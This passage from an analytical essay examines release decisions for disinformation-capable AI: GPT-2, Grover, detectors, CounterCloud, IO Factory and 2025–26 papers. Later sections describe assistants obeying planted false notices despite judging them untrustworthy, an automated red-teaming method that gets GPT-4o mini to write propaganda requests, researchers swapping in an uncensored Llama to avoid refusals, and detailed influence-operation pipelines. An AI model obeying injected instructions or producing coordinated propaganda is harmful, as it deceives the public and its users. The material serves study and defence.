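The objection about reproducibility was more substantial. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that AI had progressed quickly because researchers could immediately check and extend each other's work, and that a prominent laboratory's secrecy might spread. He thought that restricting access was the only protection against destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as faked photographs, lose most of their power once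 the public knows about them. Photoshop did little harm, he argued, because everyone knows that people can edit pictures. Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes help, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date, since it had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months.

The Photoshop comparison works better for fake news articles than for fake crowds. A reader who doubts a photograph can look for another source, but knowing that some comments are machine-written doesn't tell a reader which of 40 commenters exist. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, made the related point that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

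### Students who rebuilt the model

In August 2019, between the third and fourth releases, two master's students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no experience with language models. They adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Google provided the computing time, which they valued at about $50,000, through a programme for researchers. On most tests the copy predicted text about as well as the original. They argued that because so many people could do the same, releasing the model would do little harm and would help others build detectors for generated text.

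Connor Leahy, a student who had tried the same thing earlier in the summer, decided not to release his model. In June he had announced that he would release it on July 1, published his reasons, and invited people to prove him wrong. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not change his mind, but a further conversation about future models did. It persuaded him that if somebody eventually built a dangerous system, researchers would need to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns, and that publishing in defiance of OpenAI would weaken that habit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later included the episode in its history of the debate over publication norms.

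His decision to withhold the model made little difference, because the copy was poor. In *Addendum*, a follow-up note, Leahy compared the two models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. He doubted that his model was as capable as the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still held it back, partly because releasing it might have given others a head start on a stronger model and would have undercut his argument.

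Security specialists generally distrust security through obscurity, a defence that works only as long as attackers do not know something. OpenAI conceded that withholding GPT-2 had this weakness. It acknowledged in February that others could reproduce the model, and in November it wrote that motivated actors could do so without any release. A comparable model became public about six months into the delay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of that class at around $20 by then, a 2,500th of the Brown estimate.

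The value of the six-month delay depends partly on which attackers do the most damage. EleutherAI, a research group that Leahy later co-founded, argues that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably do more than 99% of the damage, and that these actors will get the technology regardless, so it has released its own models openly. If EleutherAI is right, staged release mostly delays people who would have done little harm. EleutherAI states this as a belief about harmful technology in general, and nobody has good enough measurements to test it for influence operations. Cheap commercial networks could plausibly do a fair share of the damage, and a six-month delay might have slowed some of them.

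### Later attempts at staging

OpenAI's staged release depended on the unreleased models staying private. Stability AI kept the weights of Stable Diffusion private for only 12 days after it began hosted access in August 2022. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, researchers with access could get the weights from Hugging Face, and a public release would follow. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that the model reportedly appeared on the message board 4chan before its release date, and that users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. Twelve days is too short for the kind of study OpenAI's partners carried out. Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

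Meta had the same experience in 2023 with LLaMA, the ancestor of the models that CopyCop later ran. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how a 4chan user posted a link to the whole set of models soon after Meta began taking applications for access. OpenAI probably avoided such a leak because it shared the larger models with only a few partners it knew. A laboratory that approves more applicants has to trust more people, any one of whom can end the staged release by leaking the models.

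Many large companies instead kept their models' weights private and sold access. Solaiman found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for the most powerful systems from large companies. Caution about misuse may explain some of this, but a company that sells access also has a commercial reason to keep its weights private.

Laboratories have since disagreed about whether pre-release testing should cover persuasion. In 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for, included persuasion among its four tracked risks. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and said it would handle persuasion by investigating misuse and through usage rules for its products, including limits on political campaigning. Those measures have little effect on downloadable models such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI released a few months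 later.

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Most influence operations would fall well below it. A model that only made fake commenters cheaper to run, roughly what OpenAI feared from GPT-2, would probably not reach it.

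## Grover: a fake-news generator released to improve detection

In the spring of 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions of GPT-2, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model designed to write fake news. They began releasing it in June. Unlike OpenAI, they argued that keeping such a model private would hurt defenders, because a program that writes propaganda is also the best tool for spotting it. This is an example of defensive publication, the practice of publishing an offensive tool so that others can study it and prepare. Yejin Choi, a professor on the team, told GeekWire, "We have to be one step ahead of potential misuse."

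### One model that writes and detects

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) gave Grover the same architecture as GPT-2. They trained it in three sizes, and the largest, Grover-Mega, had 1.5 billion parameters, like the full GPT-2. Unlike GPT-2, Grover was trained only on news, using RealNews, a 120-gigabyte collection that the team gathered from 5,000 news sites.

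Grover treats an article as five fields: website, date, authors, headline and body. A user fills in some of them and the model writes the rest. In the paper's main example, the user supplies a website, a date and a headline about a link between vaccines and autism. Grover writes the article, generates an author's name and then replaces the headline with one that fits the article better. This gave users more control than GPT-2, which continued whatever text they typed.

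The researchers built a detector from a copy of Grover saved slightly earlier in its training, so that the detector and the generator would not be identical. They added a small layer that classified each article as human- or machine-written, based on the model's internal state at the end of the text. They then trained the detector on labelled examples of both.

Zellers and colleagues thought Grover was good at detecting its own text because of how language models choose words. At each step the model ranks the possible next words by probability, and users usually exclude the least likely ones, because the text otherwise drifts away from normal language. If they exclude the words that make up the bottom 4% of the probability, a human writer would still pick one of those words about 4% of the time, according to the model's probabilities. The chance that a person avoids them throughout is 96%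 for one word, about 1.7% for 100 words, and roughly one in 700 million for 500 words, whereas the model always avoids them. A detector can notice this difference only if it ranks words in much the same way as the model that wrote the text, and Grover's own rankings are the closest match.

### Tests on readers and detectors

Crowd workers rated real news, human-written propaganda and Grover's version of each, with 100 articles in each group and three raters per article. On average, they gave the human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's version 2.42. They rated real news above Grover's imitations of it.

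Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a matter of style, and did not report whether they believed it. In one pair from the paper, an article against water fluoridation from the site Natural News scored 1.7, and Grover's version, written in the style of the Huffington Post, scored 2.7. Some of the gain may therefore have come from imitating a more respectable outlet. The raters also found that Grover's propaganda matched its headlines slightly less well than the human-written propaganda did, a drawback for anyone trying to convey a specific message.

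The detection test simulated a platform that had blocked one propagandist and kept the propagandist's articles. Detectors could train on unlimited older news but only 5,000 Grover articles, paired with 5,000 recent human-written ones. They then labeled 8,000 new articles, half of them written by Grover-Mega, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best other detectors.

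Much of that difference came from size. The Grover detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest rivals had about 355 million. In the paper's detailed results, a 355-million-parameter Grover scored 79.5% and the best rival scored 70.1%, a little below its headline figure. On these numbers, Grover led by about nine points at a similar size, and making it bigger added another twelve.

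A further experiment tested detectors when the defender had very few articles by Grover-Mega. Trained on those alone, the detectors did no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover to the training set raised accuracy to about 78%. This result supports a partial release, since the smaller model gave defenders a good part of the benefit.

### From an application form to an open download

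The team began with a partial release. It published the code and the two smaller models, and put a demonstration online that anyone could use. GeekWire's staff used it to generate a convincing report that Microsoft was in talks to buy Nintendo. Researchers had to apply for RealNews and the large model, Grover-Mega, which more than 30 teams received. This limited who could modify Grover-Mega or run it in bulk, but members of the public could still generate fake articles with Grover.

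On September 17, 2019, the team dropped the form for Grover-Mega but kept it for RealNews. It explained that the model had little use outside research, because an online demonstration was available and the model was expensive to run, and that other groups had since released large language models. OpenAI was still withholding its own model of the same size. The release of Grover's code had already weakened that delay, because Brown University students had adapted the code to rebuild GPT-2 in August.

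Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, gave three reasons for the release in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He argued that the danger was limited because Grover's articles were not as good as human ones and detectors could catch them. He added that Grover could spot GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without having been trained on any of them, and that propagandists would still need a lot of human labour to keep the text on message.

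Grover was also cheap to reproduce. The team spent about $10,000 collecting the data and $25,000 on two weeks of computing. Zellers thought a serious adversary would train a larger model instead of using Grover.

His last argument was that researchers need the weights, because defenders have to study the strongest attack available, try different ways of generating text and retrain the model as a detector. He considered a compromise in which researchers could query the model without seeing its weights, but expected it to either allow misuse or hinder research.

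The argument about cost applies only to adversaries with money and skilled staff, and the release gave everyone else the trained model for free. The other two arguments are hard to combine. If Grover was too weak to do much damage, detecting its output did little to protect anyone, so the benefit had to come from what researchers learned about stronger generators.

Zellers acknowledged weaknesses in the process. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and he wrote that the team had made the rules "in a completely unilateral way". Another group with a larger model could choose different rules. He suggested that researchers could submit the code for a small version of a risky model with their paper, and that peer reviewers could then vote on whether to release the trained weights. Reviewers of AI papers would be good judges of the code, but most know little about how propagandists work.

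### Does a detector need the generator's weights?

OpenAI tested the central claim within months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* says the company based its November 2019 detector on RoBERTa, a language model designed to fill in missing words, not to write text. RoBERTa has a different architecture from GPT-2 and splits text into different units, but it recognised GPT-2's text better than detectors built from GPT-2 models of equivalent capacity. OpenAI called this partly contrary to the Grover findings.

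The result matters for release decisions because the team warned on its project page, *Grover* (2019), that strong detectors will also be strong generators. If that were always true, nobody could publish a good detector without also releasing a good propaganda generator. RoBERTa shows that a strong detector need not be a strong generator. OpenAI also trained its detector on GPT-2's output, and it had published samples from all four model sizes in May, six months before it released the largest weights. A laboratory can therefore give defenders training material without releasing the generator.

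Defenders need samples from the right model, however. OpenAI found that detectors trained on text from a small GPT-2 did worse on text from a larger one. Retraining the generator also makes detection harder. Grover missed most of the Middlebury Institute's extremist texts, although another group used it to detect GPT-2's fake Amazon reviews with 97% accuracy.

A much larger test reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal. They set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained on the same version's rewrites caught a median of 99.9%. Those trained only on the company's earlier versions usually caught more than 85%, but just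 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. A few thousand sample texts fixed the problem for both models, although GPT-5's weights are private and Muse-Glimmer's are public. Anyone with paid access to a model can produce such samples until the company retires it, while public weights stay available.

Newer general-purpose models can also detect AI text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 models a single document and simply asked who wrote it. The best models matched commercial detectors. Across the 61 models with a general ability score, that score correlated strongly with detection accuracy (0.94), which supports Zellers and colleagues' claim that good writers make good detectors. But Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for the detection company Pangram, saw little sign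 that models recognise their own writing best. The strongest detectors were closed models. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote the prose 94% of the time, against 83% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model.

### How well detection works now

Detectors now wrongly flag very little human writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy and its competitor GPTZero claims 99.39%. Independent tests partly support these claims. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested both products on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, and neither made a mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, as long as "mixed" verdicts did not count as AI. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram wrongly flagged one human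 abstract in 5,000.

Desai and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 100 of the 1,000,000 hypothetical comments in the GPT-2 example, instead of 49,500. But a rate based on a single error is very uncertain, and the test documents averaged 751 words. Fake comments are usually far shorter, and short texts are harder to judge. OpenAI's 2019 detector needed about 70 words to reach 90% accuracy.

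Detectors still miss a lot of AI-written text outside controlled tests. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two leading products on 1,000 newspaper articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 as human-written, so at least one product was wrong about each of those 108, but nobody knows which.

Detectors are particularly weak on rewritten text. *ARB* (2026), which introduces a test set for detectors, cites an experiment in which translating, summarising or rewording ChatGPT's answers lowered detectors' accuracy by 12 to 13 points. Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewritten abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno also tried two ways of covering all 23 model versions at once. Running 23 detectors side by side caught nearly everything but flagged about one human abstract in eight. A single detector trained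 on all the versions rarely flagged human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. This weakness matters for influence operations because networks such as CopyCop mostly rewrite existing news articles.

The free detectors that researchers have published perform worse. Nakajima and Mizuno tested four of them, including OpenAI's GPT-2 detector from 2019, and each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model version. Another of the four, Binoculars, compares two openly available language models' predictions for a text, so it depends on released models. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) found it 99.96% accurate on old Washington Post articles, but people wrote all of them, so the test showed only that Binoculars rarely mistakes human writing for AI output. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that later evaluations put OpenAI's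 detector well below its original 95%, and that the company withdrew newer detectors over accuracy and bias problems.

Detecting AI text is also less useful for finding propaganda than it was in 2019. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) used a detector to estimate that the share of machine-written articles on misinformation sites rose by 474% between January 2022 and May 2023, from a base of only 0.39%, while the share on mainstream sites rose by 57.3%. Honest newsrooms have since adopted the same tools, and *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) argues that detecting machine text is no longer an adequate way to find fake news. A platform that removed every machine-written post would also remove posts by genuine users who had asked a chatbot to fix their grammar.

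### Released models in a real investigation

CopyCop provides a test on a real operation. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's websites for *Propaganda Forensics*. Their most direct evidence of AI use was remnants of the model's instructions that the operators had carelessly left in the text. These appeared on 50 of the sites, in roughly 9% of all the articles. One article ended with the model's own checklist, which listed criticism of Emmanuel Macron and praise of Vladimir Putin as done.

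Icard and colleagues then tried to identify the model. Language models tend to change machine-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it, so they had seven open-weight models rewrite the CopyCop articles and a set of genuine French news stories. All three Llama models that Recorded Future suspected behaved as predicted. So did two models from the Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, and one of those showed the strongest effect. The results therefore supported the suspicion about Llama but did not confirm it. The method took about 95 hours of computing on a graphics processor for each model.

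This is probably the clearest benefit that released generators have brought to the study of a real campaign. Anyone can download the uncensored Llama models, so CopyCop could use them and the researchers could test them.

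## CounterCloud and IO Factory: automated influence systems built by researchers

Grover could write a convincing fake article, but a person still had to choose the subject, publish the text and find readers for it. In 2023 a developer using the name Nea Paw automated most of that work in a system called CounterCloud. Three years later academics built IO Factory, in which AI agents plan and run an entire campaign inside a simulated social network. Neither system posted anything to real users, but the builders still had to decide how much to reveal about how their systems worked.

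### How CounterCloud worked

Paw, who claimed to be a cybersecurity professional and stayed anonymous, designed CounterCloud to argue with articles and tweets without human help. Paw gave it a set of opinions to promote, a set to oppose, and a list of news sites and Twitter accounts to watch. The test case set the United States against Russia, partly because Russian state media published something new to answer every few minutes. Paw also had it take a pro-Biden, anti-Trump line, which gave it Western articles to answer as well.

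A filter that Paw called the gatekeeper selected which articles to answer. ChatGPT then wrote a counter-article, which could include invented events or cast doubt on the original, according to Business Insider's *A developer built a 'propaganda machine' using OpenAI tech* (2023). The system added a fake journalist with a name, biography and photograph. Some articles also got invented reader comments or a recording of a newsreader. On Twitter, the system drafted replies to opposing posts and selected friendly ones to like or repost.

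Paw had all this running within about a month and left it unattended for three days. Paw then spent another two weeks rebuilding it around an open-weight model, and judged that it worked almost as well. So even in 2023, an operator banned by OpenAI could probably have switched to a private model with two weeks' work. Uncensored models also produced hate speech with very little encouragement. Paw found this upsetting and limited hate speech to one of the seven types of fake comment.

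### What the $400 paid for

The $400 reported for CounterCloud was its monthly running cost, not the price of building it. Business Insider reported under $400 a month, after two months of development. PGI, a security company, also gave a monthly figure and put the number of engineers at two. Some accounts mention $800, which is two months at the same rate. None of these figures includes the developers' time, which would have cost far more at ordinary wages.

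At the reported output of 20 articles and 50 tweets a day, $400 a month comes to about 19 cents an item. Musser estimated that a post written by a person cost 44 cents, and many of CounterCloud's items were full articles. But the comparison is too favorable to CounterCloud, because nobody checked its output before "publication" and Paw spent nothing on building accounts that real people might follow.

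Paw also said the output was convincing 90% of the time. PGI objected that the developers never explained how they measured "convincing". The Grover team, by contrast, had asked crowd workers to rate Grover's articles. PGI also pointed out that CounterCloud struggled to work conspiracy theories into news-style articles. CounterCloud did show that one or two people could connect existing services into a loop that ran for several days without their intervention.

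### Whether the demonstration was irresponsible

Paw kept the articles behind a password and never sent the tweets, which appeared only on CounterCloud's own site. Paw said that deploying the system would have meant spreading disinformation, after which "there is no knowing where it would end up". The public got a video describing the system, but no code. In *Hacking Reality*, a talk outline for the security conference Hackfest, Banias (2023) promised to explain CounterCloud's architecture and risks, and answered "No" when the organisers asked about releasing a tool.

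This approach dealt with the product and data hazards but not the attention hazard. Anyone who saw the coverage learned that a small team could automate a fake news site for a few hundred dollars a month. That is the main reason to call the demonstration irresponsible. Paw's defence was that people would resist such systems better if they had seen how one worked.

Paw thought that opening CounterCloud to everyone would do more good than keeping it private. Visitors to a site clearly marked as disinformation would have seen how the system worked and entered their own topics and news sources. Public access would have been a product hazard, because a visitor could copy an article without the warning.

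The Debrief, which broke the story, quoted the commentator Tim Boucher. In *In The Debrief on AI-Powered Disinformation & CounterCloud*, Boucher argued for making such tools open source, so that people could study them and groups with different views could balance each other. The first reason is the usual case for defensive publication. The second is weaker, because campaigns with different politics would all still hide who was speaking, and readers would face more fake crowds. Boucher also thought it prudent to assume that intelligence agencies had already built something similar. If so, publishing the code would mostly have helped smaller groups.

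Other people complained that Paw had been too careful, since a private system can't show whether anyone would be fooled. That is true, but finding out would have meant deceiving people without their consent, as University of Zurich researchers later did on Reddit. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that their accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

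It is hard to tell whether the publicity did any harm. CopyCop later filled fake news sites with articles that language models had rewritten, which is quite close to what CounterCloud did. But rewriting news with a chatbot is an obvious idea, so the resemblance is weak evidence of copying.

### Propaganda personas on small models

Paw's experiment with an open-weight model was brief and informal. In August 2025 Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, tested such models more systematically. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) examined whether models small enough to run on high-end consumer hardware could keep up a political persona across many conversations.

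He defined eight personas, each with a political position, a style and a tone, such as far right, empathetic and analytical. Each persona replied to 180 old threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. In one condition it answered the original post, and in the other it answered the comment that had changed the poster's mind. Three of the four models were open-weight, with 24 to 30 billion parameters. The fourth was Gemini Nano, the small model that Google builds into Chrome. Together they wrote 11,520 replies, and one of the open-weight models, Qwen3, scored them all.

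The median score for staying in character was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and the scoring model found no refusals. The choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model. Arguing with a persuasive opponent made the far-left and far-right personas more strident, raising the share of their replies that counted as extreme from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model.

These results describe text, not its effect on readers, and no person checked the scores. Qwen3 also scored its own replies, though it gave them the lowest marks for staying in character. A more worrying example appears in the appendix, where the far-right persona replies sarcastically to a thread about whether the chicken or the egg came first. Qwen3 gives the reply full marks for far-right politics even though it describes the subject as neutral, and its explanation quotes insults that do not appear in the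 printed reply. Either the appendix pairs the explanation with the wrong text or the model made up the quotes. Either way, the example suggests that Qwen3 may mistake rudeness for extremism, so the percentages for extreme replies are probably less reliable than they look.

Olejnik suggested that defenders could exploit the personas' consistency, because an account that never changes its stance or manner may be automated. But he did not measure how consistent real people are. Many committed partisans make the same argument in the same tone for years, so a detector based on this idea could flag them.

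He argued that restricting access to models would not stop such campaigns because good enough models were already public. He wanted defenders to focus on how accounts behave in conversation and on the infrastructure behind them. In *AI Propaganda Factories*, an article for King's College London, Olejnik (2025) added that hosted models are poorly suited to covert work because their providers can shut it down, though some operators have used ChatGPT anyway.

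The 2025 paper contains the full scoring instructions and a table of the personas' traits, but not the complete persona instructions or a link to code or data. The scoring instructions could help an operator check a model's output, which is the main labour cost in Musser's calculation, but they do little more than ask for a mark out of five, which any operator could think of.

Olejnik says in his ethics statement that he worked offline, posted nothing and collected no identifiable data. The statement does not cover the risks of publishing the study. He also describes the inputs as synthetic, although real Reddit users wrote the threads. The appendix reproduces one user's post word for word, with its Reddit identifier.

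### IO Factory's simulated platform

Persona-driven replies are only one part of a campaign. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate the rest, from planning to evaluation. They built on OASIS, a public simulator of a social network with accounts, follower links, posts, comments, likes and feeds. They added a campaign and a way to measure its effects.

The simulated users, called civilians, each have a personality and follow other accounts. The operators look like ordinary users to the civilians but receive private instructions from a manager, an agent that reviews the campaign's progress and never posts. On an operator's or civilian's turn, a language model sees a small part of the platform and picks one permitted action. A separate request produces any text the action needs, and the software checks the action against the rules before carrying it out.

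A campaign runs through ten phases, which the team based on models already published by CSET, the Carnegie Endowment and others. The operators first study the population (reconnaissance), work out what to say (narrative design) and set up their accounts (infrastructure). They then publish material (content production), relay it through other accounts (laundering), join ordinary conversations (integration) and push for a wider audience (amplification). In the absorption phase, they step back while civilians keep encountering the existing material. The manager then reviews the results in the adaptation phase and can send the campaign back to an earlier phase, and the campaign ends with an evaluation phase.

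### The matched baseline and the formula for opinions

Simulated users influence each other even when nobody is running a campaign. To allow for this, Olejnik and colleagues compared each campaign with a baseline run that had the same civilians, platform and rules but no operators or manager. They called the difference in outcome directional lift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average trust in an institution falls from 5.0 to 4.5 during a campaign to reduce it, and from 5.0 to 4.8 in the baseline. The directional lift is then 0.3.

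Each civilian's opinion is a number from 0 to 10. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model judges whether the post is relevant, which side it favours and how persuasive it is. The software then changes the opinion by

change = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here, p is how persuasive the post is, τ is how much the civilian trusts its source, u is a weight for that civilian, r is a weight for repetition, λ sets how quickly this type of opinion can move, d is the direction, and γ is the language model's confidence in its reading. The weight r shrinks each time the civilian sees the same item again, down to a set minimum.

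With invented values of 0.5 for p, 0.6 for τ, 0.1 for λ, 0.8 for γ and 1 for everything else, the opinion moves by 0.024 points. If the civilian trusted the source half as much, the opinion would move by 0.012 points.

Because of this formula, the experiment assumes persuasion instead of testing it. If the language model rates a post as relevant and persuasive, the civilian's opinion moves by a calculable amount. The formula also seems to exclude people who react against a message because they dislike its source, since distrust only makes the shift smaller. The runs can still test whether the agents produce posts on the right subject, get them seen and keep a long campaign going without help.

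### Results from the simulated campaigns

Olejnik and colleagues ran two main campaigns, one to raise both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and one to lower trust in public institutions. Each campaign had 10,000 civilian agents and 1,000 operator agents, all running on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. The team repeated each campaign 13 times, with a separate baseline each time.

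| Campaign's aim | Shift beyond baseline (0 to 10 scale) | Exposures that changed an opinion | Civilians' posts on the topic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

The shifts equal about 1.3% of the scale for the first two aims and 3.4% for the third, and all three were statistically significant (p < 0.001). With only 13 pairs, a p-value that low is very unlikely unless the campaign beat its baseline in nearly every pair. This shows that the simulator behaves consistently, but thousands more runs would not improve our understanding of how real people would respond.

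The setup also favored the operators. There was one operator for every ten civilians, and about half the civilians had some recorded contact with them. The reported runs apparently had no moderation, though the team planned to add it. A measure of coordinated posting was 1.000 in every active run. If that is the maximum, a platform looking for coordination might have found these accounts quickly.

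By the end, 42.6% of civilians' own posts were about public institutions. The team did not measure the topic's share in the baseline runs, so nobody knows how much of that discussion the operators caused.

The team warned that the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness", that the scoring model is not a source of truth, and that other models might behave differently. A larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators tested whether the system could work at that size, and the evidence about opinions comes from the smaller runs.

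Olejnik's blog post, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, was bolder than the paper. It explained that the campaign ran in a simulation but left out the paper's warning about real persuasion, so readers could easily conclude that the agents had shown they could change minds. That is an attention hazard for a finding about propaganda, and the paper's caution does little to reduce it for people who read only the post.

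It is debatable whether IO Factory was the first such system, since CounterCloud had already run unattended for three days. IO Factory's main advance is that its manager could change the campaign according to measured progress, while CounterCloud kept answering whatever its sources published. People still chose the aim and the limits in both systems.

### What the IO Factory team released

The IO Factory paper has no ethics statement, no statement about whether code, data or prompts are available, and no link to a repository. It does not print the prompts, and Olejnik does not mention releasing the code in his post. The paper includes the formula for changing opinions, but not the values the team gave its weights.

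This fits badly with the team's claim that IO Factory supports reproducible research. Another group could build something similar from the description, but it could not repeat the 13 pairs of runs or check how much the results depend on the weights. The team may have withheld the code to prevent misuse, or may not have prepared it yet, since it hopes to develop IO Factory into shared research infrastructure. It gave no reason, so outsiders cannot judge the decision. OpenAI and the Grover team explained their release decisions in 2019, so critics could challenge their reasons.

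### What an operator could take from a simulator

OASIS is already public, so withholding IO Factory does not keep simulated social networks away from people who run influence operations. Other groups have built similar networks to study disinformation or train staff. Releasing IO Factory would give further help through the parts it adds to OASIS, mainly the operators, the manager, the phases and the measurements.

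The operators and manager would be the easiest parts to reuse. The software that assigns roles, selects actions and keeps a thousand accounts working towards one goal does not need a simulated audience. Someone running a real operation could also leave out the simulated civilians, which presumably used much of the computing power. Because the language model can be swapped, the software could improve as open-weight models do, like the bot frameworks described earlier.

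An operator would still have to connect IO Factory to real platforms, which means creating accounts that look genuine, getting past automation checks and replacing accounts that platforms remove. The system does none of this because its operators start with accepted accounts. That work is probably harder than coordination for most operators, so releasing the code would save them less effort than the word "autonomous" suggests.

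The manager would also work less well outside the simulator. IO Factory gives it summaries of how civilians' opinions are changing, and the reconnaissance phase produces estimates of who is susceptible. Real operators can see neither. They can count views, likes and replies, but these are poor evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

An operator might instead use the whole simulator to rehearse, trying out several messages and posting the one that moves the simulated civilians most. At present this would mainly show which message a language model rates as persuasive. Rehearsal would be more useful if researchers calibrated the simulator against real audiences, which Olejnik and colleagues consider necessary before anyone draws conclusions about the outside world. Calibration would also help defenders, but if a team had already released everything, operators would have most of what they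 needed to use the improvement.

Planning and coordination may also not be what holds real campaigns back. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the analysis firm Graphika, that campaigns using AI had become faster and larger. DiResta (2026) pointed out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still unclear whether such campaigns influence public opinion. A system that produces even more posts may therefore not add much.

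Defenders could use IO Factory to test how changes to a platform's ranking or moderation rules affect a campaign's reach, which they can't easily do on a real network. They could also train detectors on its records, because every simulated post is labelled to show whether an operator wrote it. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) did something similar with a much simpler setup, placing AI-generated messages in real streams of posts, training detectors to find them, and grouping the results by user, topic and time to reveal small campaigns. Applied to posts from the 2024 US presidential election, the method showed rising amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Those posts had no labels, so nobody can be sure how many of the detections were right.

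Grimme's study needed artificial messages but no manager or autonomous operators, which suggests that the IO Factory team could help defenders without releasing everything. Publishing the records of the simulated runs, the measurement code and the weights in the formula would let others check the results and train detectors, and would give very little help to anyone running an influence operation. The team could share the operator and manager code only with researchers it has vetted, at least until somebody has tested how much work it takes to connect that code to a real platform.

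## Prompts and synthetic disinformation: what papers of 2025 and 2026 released

Unlike the IO Factory team, most researchers who generate disinformation now explain their release choices in a short ethics statement at the end of the paper. Seven papers from 2025 and 2026 were all meant to help people or machines resist false information, but the researchers disagreed about which parts of their work were safe to publish.

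### What the seven teams built and released

Two of the teams each had a Llama model write about 10,000 pieces of misinformation. *MPCG* (Chong, Tang and Tung, 2025) simulated how a political claim changes as people with different views pass it on. The team started with 678 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, split equally among true, half-true and false. They used an uncensored version of Llama 3.1, because the standard version often refused, to restate each claim as a Democrat, a Republican and a moderate might put it. After three rounds they had 10,170 new claims. Programs that sort claims into true, half true and false scored up to 49.7% lower on these than on the originals.

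*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when AI agents debate a question after some of them have read something false. Its dataset, MINT, contains 10,278 passages, nine for each of 1,142 test questions. A model wrote the passages under instructions to steer the reader towards a wrong answer, in styles that included propaganda, hoax and conspiracy theory.

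In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent AI assistants 196 false notices, such as payment demands and schedule changes. The assistants often complied with a notice even after rating it untrustworthy. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models to write propaganda articles and then trained one of them, Llama 3.1, to stop. The best training method cut the share of its articles that a classifier labelled as propaganda from 77% to 10%.

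In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) automated red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Their software sorts published fact-checks into recurring stories, maps the people and places in each one, and has a model write requests for a tweet that promotes the story. GPT-4o mini complied with more than 95% of these requests.

The last two teams wanted to find existing disinformation. In *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) generated imitation climate denial and used it as a search query to find real examples. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,600 news articles for the MALINT dataset. Trained annotators, supervised by professional fact-checkers, labelled 584 of the articles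 as disinformation and recorded what each seemed intended to achieve, such as undermining trust in public institutions.

| Team | Published | Held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
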